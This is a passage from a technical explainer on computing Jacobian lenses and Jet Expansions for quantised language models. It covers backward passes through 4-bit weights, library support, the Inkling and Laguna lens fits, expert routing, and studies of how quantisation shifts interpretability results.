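Another way to avoid computing a full Jacobian is to ask which parts of the network produced an output. In a network with two linear blocks, A₁ and A₂, the answer is exact:

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1$$

Each of the four terms is a path from input to output. One skips both blocks, two go through one block each, and one goes through both. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to nonlinear networks with a method called Jet Expansions, which uses only the model, with no training and no text to fit on.

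The difficulty is that a nonlinear block's output for a sum of inputs generally isn't the sum of its outputs for each input. Jet Expansions approximates the block with jets, which are Taylor series cut off after a chosen order. Suppose a block squares its input and receives 1 from one path and 3 from another, so its output is 16. The first-order jet around 1 gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, and the one around 3 gives 9 + 6 × 1 = 15. Jet Expansions takes a weighted average of the two, which is 11 with equal weights, and records the difference of 5 from the true output as a remainder. In a real block, the first-order term is the block's Jacobian, evaluated at the input from one path, multiplied by the rest of the input.

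Applying this expansion at each block splits the output into one term per path plus a remainder. A network with 160 blocks, such as Llama 3.3 70B, has 2¹⁶⁰ paths, so the user must choose a few. For each expansion point, the method needs one forward pass and as many backward passes as the order of the jet. The logit lens is a special case of the method in which the jet has order zero.

The paths and the remainder always add up to the model's output because the remainder is defined as the output minus the sum of the paths. Chen and colleagues warn that the remainder doesn't generally vanish at higher orders, and they present the method as a way to rewrite a computation, not approximate it. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how large the remainder is for the chosen paths.

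*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, measured this on GPT models with 100 sentences. The logits from the paths had an average cosine similarity close to 1 with the model's own. Cosine similarity is a lenient test for logits, because they often share a large common component that doesn't affect the probabilities. For example, the logits (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but favour different words. Comparing the predicted probabilities would be a stricter test.

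Paths that skip attention depend on only one token, so a program can evaluate them for the entire vocabulary and produce a table of which words tend to follow which. Chen and colleagues used such tables to compare Llama 2 7B with its chat version. The probability of toxic word pairs barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377, while the score on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, fell from 21.25 to 0. They conclude that the chat model retains toxic knowledge, and their tests with explicit prompts support this. The table alone can't establish it, because chat training may work mainly through attention, which these paths leave out.

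### Choosing a method

The table gives the number of passes for one prompt with Llama 3.3 70B, unless it says otherwise.

| Question | Method | Passes | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens affect one word's score, the distribution or the confidence? | Jacobian Scopes | 1 backward | All other output directions, and the sign of the effect |
| How strongly does an activation promote any of 50 chosen words? | Lens directions for those words | 50 backward per fitting prompt | All other words |
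| What does the lens show for one activation? | Jacobian-vector product | 1 forward-mode per fitting prompt and layer | Reuse for other activations |
| Which 16 directions have the largest gains for one token? | Repeated products with J and its transpose | About 144, half of them backward | Smaller gains and exact reconstruction |
| How large are all the gains together? | 32 random probes | 32 backward | The individual directions, and up to about 25 percent accuracy |
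| Is the computed Jacobian correct along one direction? | Finite differences | 2 forward | Accuracy, through rounding and curvature |
| How much do chosen paths contribute? | Jet Expansions | 1 forward per expansion point, plus 1 backward per order | Whatever falls into the remainder |
| What is every entry of the matrix? | Row-by-row computation | 8,192 backward | Only the effects of curvature |

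## Running backward passes through a quantised model

Much of the software for 4-bit models is designed for generating text, which needs only forward passes. Computing a Jacobian of such a model also needs backward passes. The mathematics is simple when only the weights are quantised, so most of the difficulty is in the software.

### The derivative of a quantised layer

Let Ŵ be the matrix that a program gets when it converts a layer's stored codes back into ordinary numbers. The layer computes y = Ŵx. The codes and scales stay fixed throughout the analysis, so Ŵ is a constant matrix like any other. If g is the column vector of derivatives with respect to y, the derivatives with respect to x are

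$$\hat{W}^{\top} g$$

As an example, arrange the four weights from the rounding example in the first section as a two-by-two matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & -0.11 \\ 0.03 & -0.70 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.1 \\ 0.0 & -0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

With g = (1, 2), the backward pass gives (0.4, −1.5) through the quantised layer and (0.48, −1.51) through the original. The first result is the exact derivative of the quantised layer, and it differs from the second only because quantisation changed the weights.

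An activation Jacobian doesn't use derivatives with respect to the weights, so it isn't affected by the problem that quantisation causes for gradient descent. *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (Answer.AI, 2024) explains that a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot update it. This is why people sometimes say that a quantised model can't be differentiated.

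QLoRA, a common fine-tuning method, already relies on the derivatives needed for a Jacobian. It freezes the 4-bit weights and trains small 16-bit matrices, called adapters, alongside them. The gradient for an adapter in an early layer passes back through all the later quantised layers, so every training step includes the kind of backward pass described here. *QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs* reports training a 65-billion-parameter model this way on one 48 GB GPU.

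### When the activations are rounded too

Rounding activations creates a mathematical problem for derivatives. With a scale of 1, an activation of 2.6 rounds to 3, the nearest NVFP4 value. Any input between 2.5 and 3.5 also rounds to 3, so the derivative at 2.6 is zero. But moving the input from 2.45 to 2.55 changes the result from 2 to 3, a slope of 10. Neither slope describes how the layer responds to changes of a useful size.

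A straight-through estimate replaces the derivative of the rounding step with 1. The forward pass still rounds, but the backward pass treats the rounded value as if it were the original. 1 is a sensible average slope, because the rounded value rises from 0 to 6 as the input does. The estimate relies on the changes of interest being large compared with the gaps between levels, or on errors in many activations roughly cancelling. It usually also leaves out how the scale depends on the largest activation in each block.

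Training can work well with straight-through gradients. Huang and colleagues describe a video model whose adapters are trained on a frozen backbone with 4-bit weights and activations. Training only needs gradients that reduce the loss on average, but in a Jacobian analysis the derivatives themselves are the result. A straight-through Jacobian should therefore be reported as an estimate.

It also fails the reconstruction test for a detached Jacobian, because the linear map uses x where the model used the rounded value of x. Holding the ratio of the rounded value to x fixed, as with a gate, would restore the exact match.

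The easiest solution is to keep the weights in 4 bits and the activations in 16. The activations are still rounded, but much more finely. In bf16, the 16-bit format most large models use, neighbouring numbers differ by less than 1 percent, whereas the two largest NVFP4 values, 4 and 6, differ by 50 percent.

The same model file can run with 4-bit or 16-bit activations, depending on the GPU. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists the NVFP4 version of Inkling, a very large open model, with 4-bit activations on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and 16-bit activations on the older H200. Someone who moves an analysis to newer hardware should check whether the software now rounds the activations to 4 bits.

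### Obstacles in the software

The first thing to look for is a missing backward pass. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, and kernels for quantised models often convert the weights and multiply by them in one step. PyTorch can't differentiate such a kernel automatically, so somebody has to write its backward pass. If nobody has, the program may stop with an error, or treat the kernel's output as a constant and carry on.

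Serving formats cause a related problem because they often store the codes in an order that suits one forward kernel, while the backward pass needs the transpose. In NVFP4, the 16 values that share a scale usually lie along the dimension that the forward multiplication sums over, but a fast 4-bit backward multiplication needs blocks along the other dimension. If the software requantises the transposed matrix to get them, the backward pass uses slightly different weights from the forward pass and no longer gives the exact derivative.

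Both problems disappear if the program converts the weights to 16 bits and uses ordinary matrix multiplication. Yinn, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *ModuLoRA*, describe a version that works with any quantisation method that has a conversion function:

1. In the forward pass, convert the layer's weights, multiply by the input and discard the converted weights.
2. Save only a reference to the codes and scales.
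3. In the backward pass, convert the weights again and multiply the incoming gradient by their transpose.
4. Discard the converted weights before moving to the next layer.

Only one converted matrix is in memory at a time. To save more memory, the program can convert one row at a time in the forward pass and one column at a time in the backward pass.

The disadvantage is that every pass repeats the conversion. For Llama 3.3 70B, reading 39 GB of codes, writing 140 GB of converted weights and reading those back takes about 0.1 seconds at 3.3 TB per second, twice as long as the arithmetic for one row of a 128-token prompt. With 64 rows in a batch, the arithmetic takes 2.9 seconds, so the conversion adds only about 3 percent.

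This custom code covers only backward passes. The forward-mode methods from the last section need a second rule, which multiplies the direction of change by Ŵ. Vectorised backward passes may need another rule.

The precision of sums matters as well. A number in bf16 has eight significant bits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and a running total of ones stops at 256. GPUs usually add the products within a matrix multiplication in float32, even when the inputs are bf16. The programmer chooses the precision of the averages over positions and prompts, which should also be computed in float32.

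### Which libraries support it

Library documentation rarely covers gradients with respect to inputs. The closest substitute is whether a library supports adapter training, which requires those gradients. The 2026 version of Hugging Face's *Overview* of quantisation methods has a column for adapter training support. The table below gives a selection from it.

| Method | Bits per weight | Adapter training |
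|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes | 4, 8 | Yes |
| GPTQModel | 2, 3, 4, 8 | Yes |
| AWQ | 4 | Yes |
| HQQ | 1 to 8 | Yes |
| compressed-tensors | 1 to 8 | Yes |
| torchao | 4, 8 | Left blank |
| FP-Quant, Four Over Six | 4 | No |
| GGUF (llama.cpp) | 1 to 8 | No |

A "yes" means that at least one code path in the library has a working backward pass, though that path may not use the fastest kernel. A "no" may only mean that nobody has connected the library to Hugging Face's adapter software. Neither answer covers forward-mode or vectorised passes.

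For a researcher who has the 16-bit weights and can choose the format, bitsandbytes is the safest option. Hugging Face's *Selecting a quantization method* calls it the most established route for QLoRA. Because bitsandbytes quantises the weights as it loads them, the Jacobian is that of the 4-bit model it produces. Analysing a developer's NVFP4 release requires code that reads NVFP4. FP-Quant and Four Over Six, the entries designed for 4-bit floating point, don't offer adapter training, so the researcher may have to write the four steps above by hand.

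Even an established library can produce wrong results without an obvious sign. While combining bitsandbytes with software that splits a model across GPUs, Answer.AI found that weights kept in CPU memory were quantised again whenever they returned to the GPU, which effectively turned them into random numbers. A Jacobian computed with those weights would have been wrong but still the right size. The team fixed the bug.

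### Fitting the weights into memory

Quantisation matters most when it changes how many machines one copy of the model needs. The table compares the size of two models' weights with the available memory, taken as 80 GB for one GPU and 141 GB for each of eight H200s.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 975 billion |
| Weights in 16 bits | 140 GB | 1,950 GB |
| Weights in 4.5 bits | 39 GB | 548 GB |
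| Hardware | One GPU, 80 GB | Eight H200s, 1,128 GB |

Hugging Face gives slightly higher memory requirements for Inkling, 2 TB in 16 bits and 600 GB in NVFP4. A running model needs some working memory, and parts of it may not be in the 4-bit format. With the NVFP4 version loaded, eight H200s still have over 500 GB free. The 16-bit version needs sixteen H200s, which means two machines that exchange vectors during every pass.

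The activations still take up as much memory as before, but this is not a big problem for short prompts. Yinn and colleagues measured 36.7 GB of memory use when fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with QLoRA on 128-token sequences. The 4-bit codes took up 32.5 GB of that, leaving about 4 GB for everything else.

Long prompts can cancel out the memory saved by quantisation. Answer.AI found in 2024 that memory use with bitsandbytes grew faster than the length of the text and eventually exceeded the unquantised model's. The cause was still under investigation. Measuring peak memory at two or three prompt lengths would show whether a current version has the same problem.

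### The Inkling lens

The largest published example is a Jacobian lens that Prime Intellect, an AI company, fitted for Inkling in July 2026. Inkling has 66 layers and uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, according to Thinking Machines' model card, *Inkling*. Each token passes through 6 of 256 experts, plus 2 shared experts that are always active.

According to the run's description, *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, the NVFP4 weights stayed in GPU memory and the gradient code converted them as needed. The code calculated in bf16 and accumulated in float32. The residual stream is 6,144 wide, so each prompt took 96 backward passes of 64 rows. These passes produced a matrix for each of the 65 layers before the last one, totalling about 9.8 GB in float32.

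Prime Intellect used 250 passages from WikiText-103, each cut to 128 tokens. Two machines with eight H200s each processed 125 passages and then combined their averages. Each passage took about 526 seconds, and each machine ran for 18.6 hours. The whole fit took 2 × 8 × 18.6, or about 300 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $900 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

Quantisation made this division of work possible because it allowed each machine to hold its own copy of the model. In 16-bit precision, the two machines together could have held only one copy.

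The GPUs were mostly idle, though. The rule from the section on time and memory gives

$$2 \times 41\ \text{billion} \times 128 \times 6{,}144 \approx 6.4 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

per prompt. Over 526 seconds, this is 123 TFLOP/s for eight GPUs, or 15 for each. An H200 can reach about 990 TFLOP/s in bf16, so the run used between 1 and 2 percent of the hardware's peak. The small GPT-2 fit described earlier reached 12 percent. At the 400 TFLOP/s per GPU assumed for the earlier estimates, each prompt would have taken 20 seconds.

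The description doesn't break down the time, but the model's size suggests some explanations. For a 128-token prompt, each layer selects experts 768 times, an average of three times for each of its 256 experts. Nearly every expert is needed in every pass, so the program has to convert most of the 975 billion weights even though each token uses only 41 billion.

Moving that much data takes too little time to be the main cause. At 4.8 TB per second for each GPU, reading the codes, writing the converted weights and reading them back would take about 0.12 seconds if all eight GPUs worked at once, whereas each pass took 5.5 seconds.

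The number of separate operations may matter more. With three matrices per expert, a pass involves about 51,000 multiplications, each of which needs its own conversion and handles only 192 vectors on average. Dividing the layers among the GPUs could also leave seven of them waiting while one works. Even with one GPU working at a time, the arithmetic would take only 1.7 seconds per pass at 400 TFLOP/s. A profile of one pass would show where the rest of the time goes, and would be useful before a 1,000-prompt fit, which would take about 1,170 GPU-hours at the published speed.

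Prime Intellect also compared the lenses from the two machines, which had used different prompts. The median similarity between matrices for the same layer was 0.997, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of vectors are arranged, ignoring rotation and overall scale. A score of 1 means the arrangements match.

The high score shows that 125 prompts were enough to get nearly the same result twice. It doesn't show how close that result is to the 16-bit model's, because both machines used the same quantised weights and would share any error those weights cause. *Laguna-XS-2.1 J-lens* addresses this by fitting 16-bit and NVFP4 lenses for a smaller model on the same prompts.

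The lens also contains nothing about how the model carries information over distances longer than 128 tokens, because the prompts are only that long. Most of Inkling's attention layers look back at most 512 tokens, and one in six can use the whole text, but in prompts this short both kinds can reach every earlier token.

### How expert routing enters the derivative

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router affects the output in two ways. It selects a set of experts S, and it gives each selected expert e a weight p. The output is

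$$y = \sum_{e \in S(x)} p_e(x)\, E_e(x)$$

where E is an expert's output. As long as the selection stays the same, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \sum_{e \in S} \left( p_e\, \frac{\partial E_e}{\partial x} + E_e\, \frac{\partial p_e}{\partial x} \right)$$

The first term is the response of the experts, and the second is the change in their weights. A conventional Jacobian includes both terms, while a detached Jacobian holds the weights fixed, so the second term is zero.

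Neither includes a change of experts. Suppose two selected experts return 10 and 2, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the output is 6.8. A third expert, which would return −5, narrowly missed selection. If a slight change in the input makes it replace the second expert at the same weight, the output falls to 4. The Jacobian does not capture this jump, because the derivative depends only on the experts that were selected.

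*DeepSeek-V4-Flash* presents two lenses for another quantised mixture-of-experts model, which has about 280 billion parameters in a mixture of 8-bit and 4-bit formats. One lens uses ordinary gradients and the other freezes the router. Both used 25 prompts. The frozen-router lens also changes the rules for normalisation, gates and shared experts, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the router.

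Averaging over prompts weights each expert by how often the router selects it. The Inkling fit used 32,000 tokens, or about 750 per expert in each layer if the router spreads its selections evenly. An expert that the model uses mainly for code or audio would contribute little to a lens fitted on Wikipedia articles.

Activation checkpointing recomputes activations during the backward pass. If they differ slightly from those in the first run, the router can choose a different expert when the scores are close, and the backward pass will then use that expert. Saving the router's choices during the forward pass prevents this and takes almost no memory.

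### Checks to run before a long computation

It's best to start by comparing a single quantised layer with an ordinary linear layer that holds the same weights, dequantised with the library's own function. Given the same input and incoming gradient, the two layers should produce exactly the same outputs and input gradients, or agree to within bf16 rounding if they add up their products in a different order. Using the original 16-bit weights instead would mix up coding errors with the effect of quantisation.

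For a linear layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix. Running one backward pass per output should therefore return the converted matrix row by row. A non-square matrix is the best choice for this check, because a missing transpose then causes an error immediately.

The next step is to use a model small enough to run both quantised and unquantised. *Inkling mini nvfp4* keeps the first few layers of Inkling and 16 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, with their trained values unchanged. It isn't meant to produce good text, but it has the same number format and data flow as the full model. An unquantised copy with the same converted weights can run in float32, because widening a bf16 number doesn't change its value.

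Finite differences work much better on this float32 copy than on the bf16 model. Both shifted runs must select the same experts as the original run, or the result will include a jump that the Jacobian leaves out. For very small models, PyTorch can also compute the whole Jacobian directly. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports a difference of less than 10⁻⁶ between that Jacobian and the one from its own row-by-row method.

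The program has to test for missing gradients inside the layers. The residual stream carries a gradient past every block unchanged, so the Jacobian is nonzero even if the quantised blocks contribute nothing. If only the experts are affected, the attention layers still contribute and the Jacobian looks quite normal. The program should therefore run each type of quantised block without the residual addition and confirm that the gradient at its input isn't zero.

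Some mistakes unrelated to quantisation are just as hard to see. An early version of the code for *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* recorded the residual stream entering each layer instead of the one leaving it. The resulting matrices belonged to the neighbouring layer, but their cosine similarity with the published lens was 0.96, so the difference could easily be mistaken for noise. Two quick tests from the same project apply to any model. The Jacobian at the target layer must be the identity matrix, and the gradient from an output position to any later input position must be zero.

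## Testing whether quantisation has changed the result

The checks in the last section show whether a program computes the quantised model's Jacobian correctly, but not whether the original model has a similar Jacobian. Someone who analyses a 4-bit copy and makes claims about the original needs evidence on both points.

### Two kinds of fidelity

Reconstruction error compares the quantised model's output ŷ with what its own detached matrices give for the same input. Quantisation shift compares the quantised model's Jacobian Ĵ with the original's:

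$$\text{reconstruction error} = \frac{\lVert \hat y - \sum_i \hat J_i^{+} x_i \rVert}{\lVert \hat y \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{quantisation shift} = \frac{\lVert \hat J - J \rVert}{\lVert J \rVert}$$

Here, the norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The left-hand formula doesn't include the original model, so even a tiny reconstruction error is no evidence about that model.

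In the small layer with four rounded weights from the last section, the Jacobian is the layer's own weight matrix, so the reconstruction error is exactly zero, but the quantisation shift is 4.5 percent. Although the shift is small, it includes a qualitative change, because rounding 0.03 to zero removed the first input's effect on the second output.

In an extreme case, a faulty quantiser could set every weight in every layer to zero. The final residual stream would then equal the last token's embedding, and the detached Jacobian would still reproduce it perfectly. The nearly exact reconstruction that Golden reports therefore tests the differentiation but not whether quantisation has damaged the weights.

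The kind of fidelity that matters depends on which model the conclusion is about. If a company deploys the 4-bit model, an analysis of that model needs no comparison with the original. The shift matters when results from one model are applied to another, as when a researcher studies a 4-bit copy because the original is too large, or fits a lens on the 16-bit model and then uses it to monitor the 4-bit one. It also matters when results from one 4-bit version of a model are applied to a different 4-bit version.

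### How errors combine across layers

Take a network of two layers with Jacobians J₁ and J₂, and suppose quantisation changes them by E₁ and E₂. The Jacobian of the whole network changes by

$$(J_2 + E_2)(J_1 + E_1) - J_2 J_1 = J_2 E_1 + E_2 J_1 + E_2 E_1$$

If both errors are small, the last term is much smaller than the others. Leaving out all such terms gives, for L layers,

$$\hat J - J \;\approx\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} J_L \cdots J_{\ell+1}\; E_\ell\; J_{\ell-1} \cdots J_1$$

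Each term passes one layer's error through all the other layers, which can amplify it or shrink it.

The total error depends heavily on whether the errors in each layer have the same sign. Suppose each of 80 layers multiplies a number by 1.05, and rounding changes the 0.05 by 10 percent. If every multiplier falls to 1.045, the product falls by 32 percent. If each multiplier rises or falls at random by the same amount, the product typically changes by only about 4 percent.

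Each layer's error E combines the direct and indirect effects of rounding described in the first section. The gated unit from the section on detached Jacobians, SiLU(2x) × 3x, has a detached slope of 5.28 at x = 1. Rounding the weight 3 to 2.9 lowers the slope to 5.11. If rounding in earlier layers also moves x from 1 to 0.95, the gate's value drops slightly and the slope falls to 4.79.

In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) tested similar approximations on a model's predictions. They scaled down the rounding errors and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. For small errors, this divergence should grow with the square of the error size. It did so to within about 5 percent on Qwen3 8B, but on OLMo 2 7B a higher-order term accounted for 22 percent of the divergence at full-size 4-bit errors.

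Assuming that the errors have random signs worked for the smaller models but not for Qwen3 32B, whose 4-bit divergence was about five times the prediction. Nearly all of the excess came from one matrix in the last layer. Quantising that matrix alone produced a KL divergence of 196 nats per 256-token sequence, compared with 27 nats for all the other matrices together. Two of the matrix's 25,600 input columns accounted for about 90 percent of the excess. None of the weight statistics that Lu and Ni tried distinguished this matrix from the others.

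Expert routing invalidates the derivation, because a small change can make the router select a different expert. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8-bit rounding changed the set of selected experts in 11.7 percent of cases, counting each token in each layer as one case. Errors a quarter of that size still changed the set in 6.6 percent of cases. Lu and Ni's formula also became less accurate as the errors shrank, whereas with a smooth function it would become more accurate. They report this only as an observation, because a control for their planned test failed. To find out how much of a Jacobian's shift comes from routing, one can make the quantised model use the original model's expert choices and recompute the Jacobian.

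### Why a leading direction can survive

A quantised Jacobian can have the same leading singular direction as the original and quite different secondary ones. The reason is a bound that the mathematician Per-Åke Wedin proved in 1972. Let E now be the change in the whole Jacobian and ‖E‖₂ its largest gain. Let θ be the largest angle between the subspaces that the top k directions span in the two models. Then

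$$\sin\theta \;\le\; \frac{\lVert E \rVert_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1} - \lVert E \rVert_2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. The angle is small if the gap between the kth gain and the next one is much larger than the error. A small case shows both outcomes:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 2.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

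The largest gain of the change is 0.2. The leading direction turns by about 1 degree, within the bound of 1.5 degrees. The direction with gain 2.1 turns by 32 degrees, because its gain differs from the next by only 0.1, so even a small error mixes the two directions. But the plane they span turns by only 1 degree.

Comparing the two models direction by direction would therefore suggest a large change where there is almost none. It's better to compare whole subspaces, each cut off at a large gap in the spectrum.

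In Golden's detached matrices, at a stable rank of 1.06, the second gain is at most a quarter of the largest. By the bound, an error with a tenth of the largest gain can therefore turn the leading direction by at most 9 degrees. The secondary directions have no such guarantee. They provided the findings that a trivial matrix couldn't have produced, such as related words in other languages, so those findings most need checking in the original model.

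### A lens in bf16 and NVFP4

*Laguna-XS-2.1 J-lens* directly measures how much quantisation shifts a Jacobian lens. Laguna XS 2.1 is a mixture-of-experts model from the AI company Poolside, with about 33 billion parameters, 40 layers and a width of 2,048. Its router selects 8 of 256 experts for each token. The July 2026 comparison was meant to show how much NVFP4 quantisation might have affected Prime Intellect's lens for Inkling.

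One lens used the bf16 weights and the other used the official NVFP4 version. The attention, router, embedding and unembedding weights are identical bit for bit in the two files. Any difference between the lenses therefore comes from quantising the experts, apart from the effect of a change of about 0.6 percent in three matrices of the first layer.

Both fits used the same 200 128-token passages from WikiText-103, split into the same eight shards of 25. They produced matrices for all 39 layers before the last. The comparison used a fixed random sample of 4,096 of the 100,352 vocabulary entries. Each lens has a direction for each of these entries at each layer, and CKA measures how similarly two lenses arrange these directions.

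| Lenses compared | CKA | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different prompts | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| bf16 and NVFP4, same prompts | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| XS 2.1 and a sibling version, XS.2, same prompts | 0.638 | 0.362 |

These are overall figures, and the one comparing the two versions is a median across layers, so a few layers could have changed much more. Anyone relying on a particular layer should compute its value from the published lens files.

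The change of version shows that the measure can detect a large difference. The effect of NVFP4 is about a fortieth of that size and, with 200 prompts, about as large as the effect of switching prompts. This doesn't show that the effect is noise, because both lenses used the same prompts, so most of the prompt noise should cancel. More prompts would reduce the noise further but would not remove the effect of quantisation.

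A stronger test is to subtract the bf16 matrix from the NVFP4 matrix in each of the eight matching shards and compare the differences. If they resemble one another, quantisation has a systematic effect, and their average estimates it.

### What the similarity index leaves out

The usual, linear form of CKA subtracts the average word direction from each lens's word directions, then makes a table of the dot products between all pairs. It treats the two lenses' tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A CKA of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees, which means the tables differ by about 13 percent of their size, not that the lenses are 99.2 percent the same.

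CKA also stays at 1 if all the directions rotate together. Suppose the original lens has the direction (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and the quantised lens has (0, 1) for "cat" and (−1, 0) for "dog". The two directions are still at right angles, so CKA is still 1. But for the activation (1, 0), the "cat" score falls from 1 to 0.

Comparing the two versions of Laguna required this property, because they represent the same words with nearly unrelated vectors. But the bf16 and NVFP4 files share their embedding and unembedding weights, so measuring the ordinary cosine similarity between the two directions for each word would be a stricter test. Comparing the top words on real activations would be an even stricter one.

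### From 33 billion to 975 billion parameters

It is reasonable to expect a similar result for Inkling, because the two NVFP4 files come from the same family of quantisation recipes and the format has one scale for every 16 weights whatever the size of the matrix. However, a result from one smaller model can't establish this.

However, Inkling has nearly 30 times as many parameters as Laguna, 66 layers instead of 40 and three times the width. Its experts have an inner dimension of 3,072, compared with 512 in Laguna. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 3 billion active parameters for XS.2, while Inkling has 41 billion. Laguna is also a coding model, so a comparison on Wikipedia articles may hardly use the experts that matter most for code.

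Lu and Ni's problem matrix is a good reason for caution, because it appeared in their 32-billion-parameter model and there was no sign of it in the dense models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

A model of intermediate size would shorten the extrapolation. In July 2026, Thinking Machines announced Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters. Its 16-bit weights would take up 552 GB, which one machine with eight H200s can hold, so fitting both lenses would be practical.

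### Features that change while perplexity improves

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) found much larger changes than the Laguna comparison did. For Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, Duan used existing sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active features. Each had been trained on the full-precision model's activations. Duan left the autoencoders unchanged and ran the same tokens through the original and quantised models, which gave two series of values for every feature.

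A feature counted as surviving if the correlation between its two series was above 0.9, and as damaged if the correlation was below 0.5. The figures cover only features active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Bits per weight | Pythia: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
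|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | 0% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +71% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +18% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +46% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of its features fell below the survival threshold. Measured a different way, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, where only half the features survived. Duan suggests that the rounding may act as mild regularisation, but hasn't tested this.

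Perplexity can miss such changes because it is an average over tokens. A feature that matters for few tokens has little effect on that average, and better predictions on some tokens can offset worse ones on others. At 7 bits, the logits were further from the original model's than at 8 bits, though perplexity was lower.

Features with higher peak activations were more likely to survive. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92 percent of features in the top quarter survived, compared with 5 percent in the bottom quarter. This makes sense if rounding adds a similar amount of noise to all features. After accounting for peak activation, rare features were no more fragile than common ones. Removing small weights instead of rounding them damaged mostly the same features, so these features seem to be fragile in themselves, not just under one compression method.

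Comparing the original model with itself gave a correlation of 1, so the pipeline itself added no changes. But the survival rates depend on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, the rate falls from 80 percent at a threshold of 0.8 to 44 percent at 0.95.

The 4-bit results probably overstate how much NVFP4 would change a model. Duan used one scale for each output of a layer, so a single scale can cover thousands of weights. Gemma's perplexity rose 46 percent as a result, far more than it should in a usable 4-bit model. Its original perplexity was also very high, at 459 with one method and 46 with the other, so the model may not have been running under normal conditions. The study does show that perplexity and features can move in opposite directions, but its percentages may not apply to other formats.

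### Neurons and attributions

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They quantised five models to 8 and 4 bits with bitsandbytes and counted their salient neurons, meaning those with an attribution above 80 percent of the highest. They computed the attributions with Integrated Gradients on a set of yes-or-no questions, for the first, middle and last layers.

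| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

The two smaller models had more salient neurons after quantisation, and Qwen 7B and Mistral had fewer. Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding noise makes small models use more neurons, while larger models lose some of their richer representations. Llama 2 7B doesn't fit this pattern, and five models from four families are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences.

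The number of dead neurons, whose activations stay close to zero on every input, hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT 6.7B, a model added for this test, 23.4 percent of neurons were dead in all three versions. The number of strongly correlated neuron pairs, a measure of redundancy, fell from 907,000 to 782,000 in the 4-bit Phi-2 but rose from 21,600 to 23,300 in the 4-bit Llama.

Singh and Sajjad found no drastic change that would discourage the use of quantisation. However, their neuron counts don't show whether an explanation of the original model also holds for the quantised one, because a count can stay the same even if the neurons in it change. Some counts also changed a lot, such as the number of salient neurons in Mistral's first layer, which fell from 513 to 142 at 4 bits. Without a noise baseline, it's hard to know which of these differences matter.

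Duan tracked each feature individually and used a coarser 4-bit format, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### Lens readouts, explanations and circuits

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing lens readouts because it refitted the Jacobian lens at each precision. It used six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and counted safety-related words in the readout just before the model's answer. The score is the probability that a dangerous prompt produces more of these words than a harmless prompt with alarming vocabulary, so 0.5 is chance.

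At 8 bits, no model's score changed by more than 0.011. At 4 bits, four models' scores changed by less than 0.01, but Qwen3 1.7B's fell from 0.895 to 0.854. The score of a Qwen3 4B variant edited to remove its refusal mechanism rose from 0.593 to 0.679. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the edit, though the share of harmful answers fell only slightly, from 90.4 to 87.5 percent.

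*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) reports that the scores of several small models shifted under 4-bit quantisation, some up and some down, by more than they varied when the lens was refitted. Both the lens and the activations changed in these tests, so the scores can't show which caused a shift.

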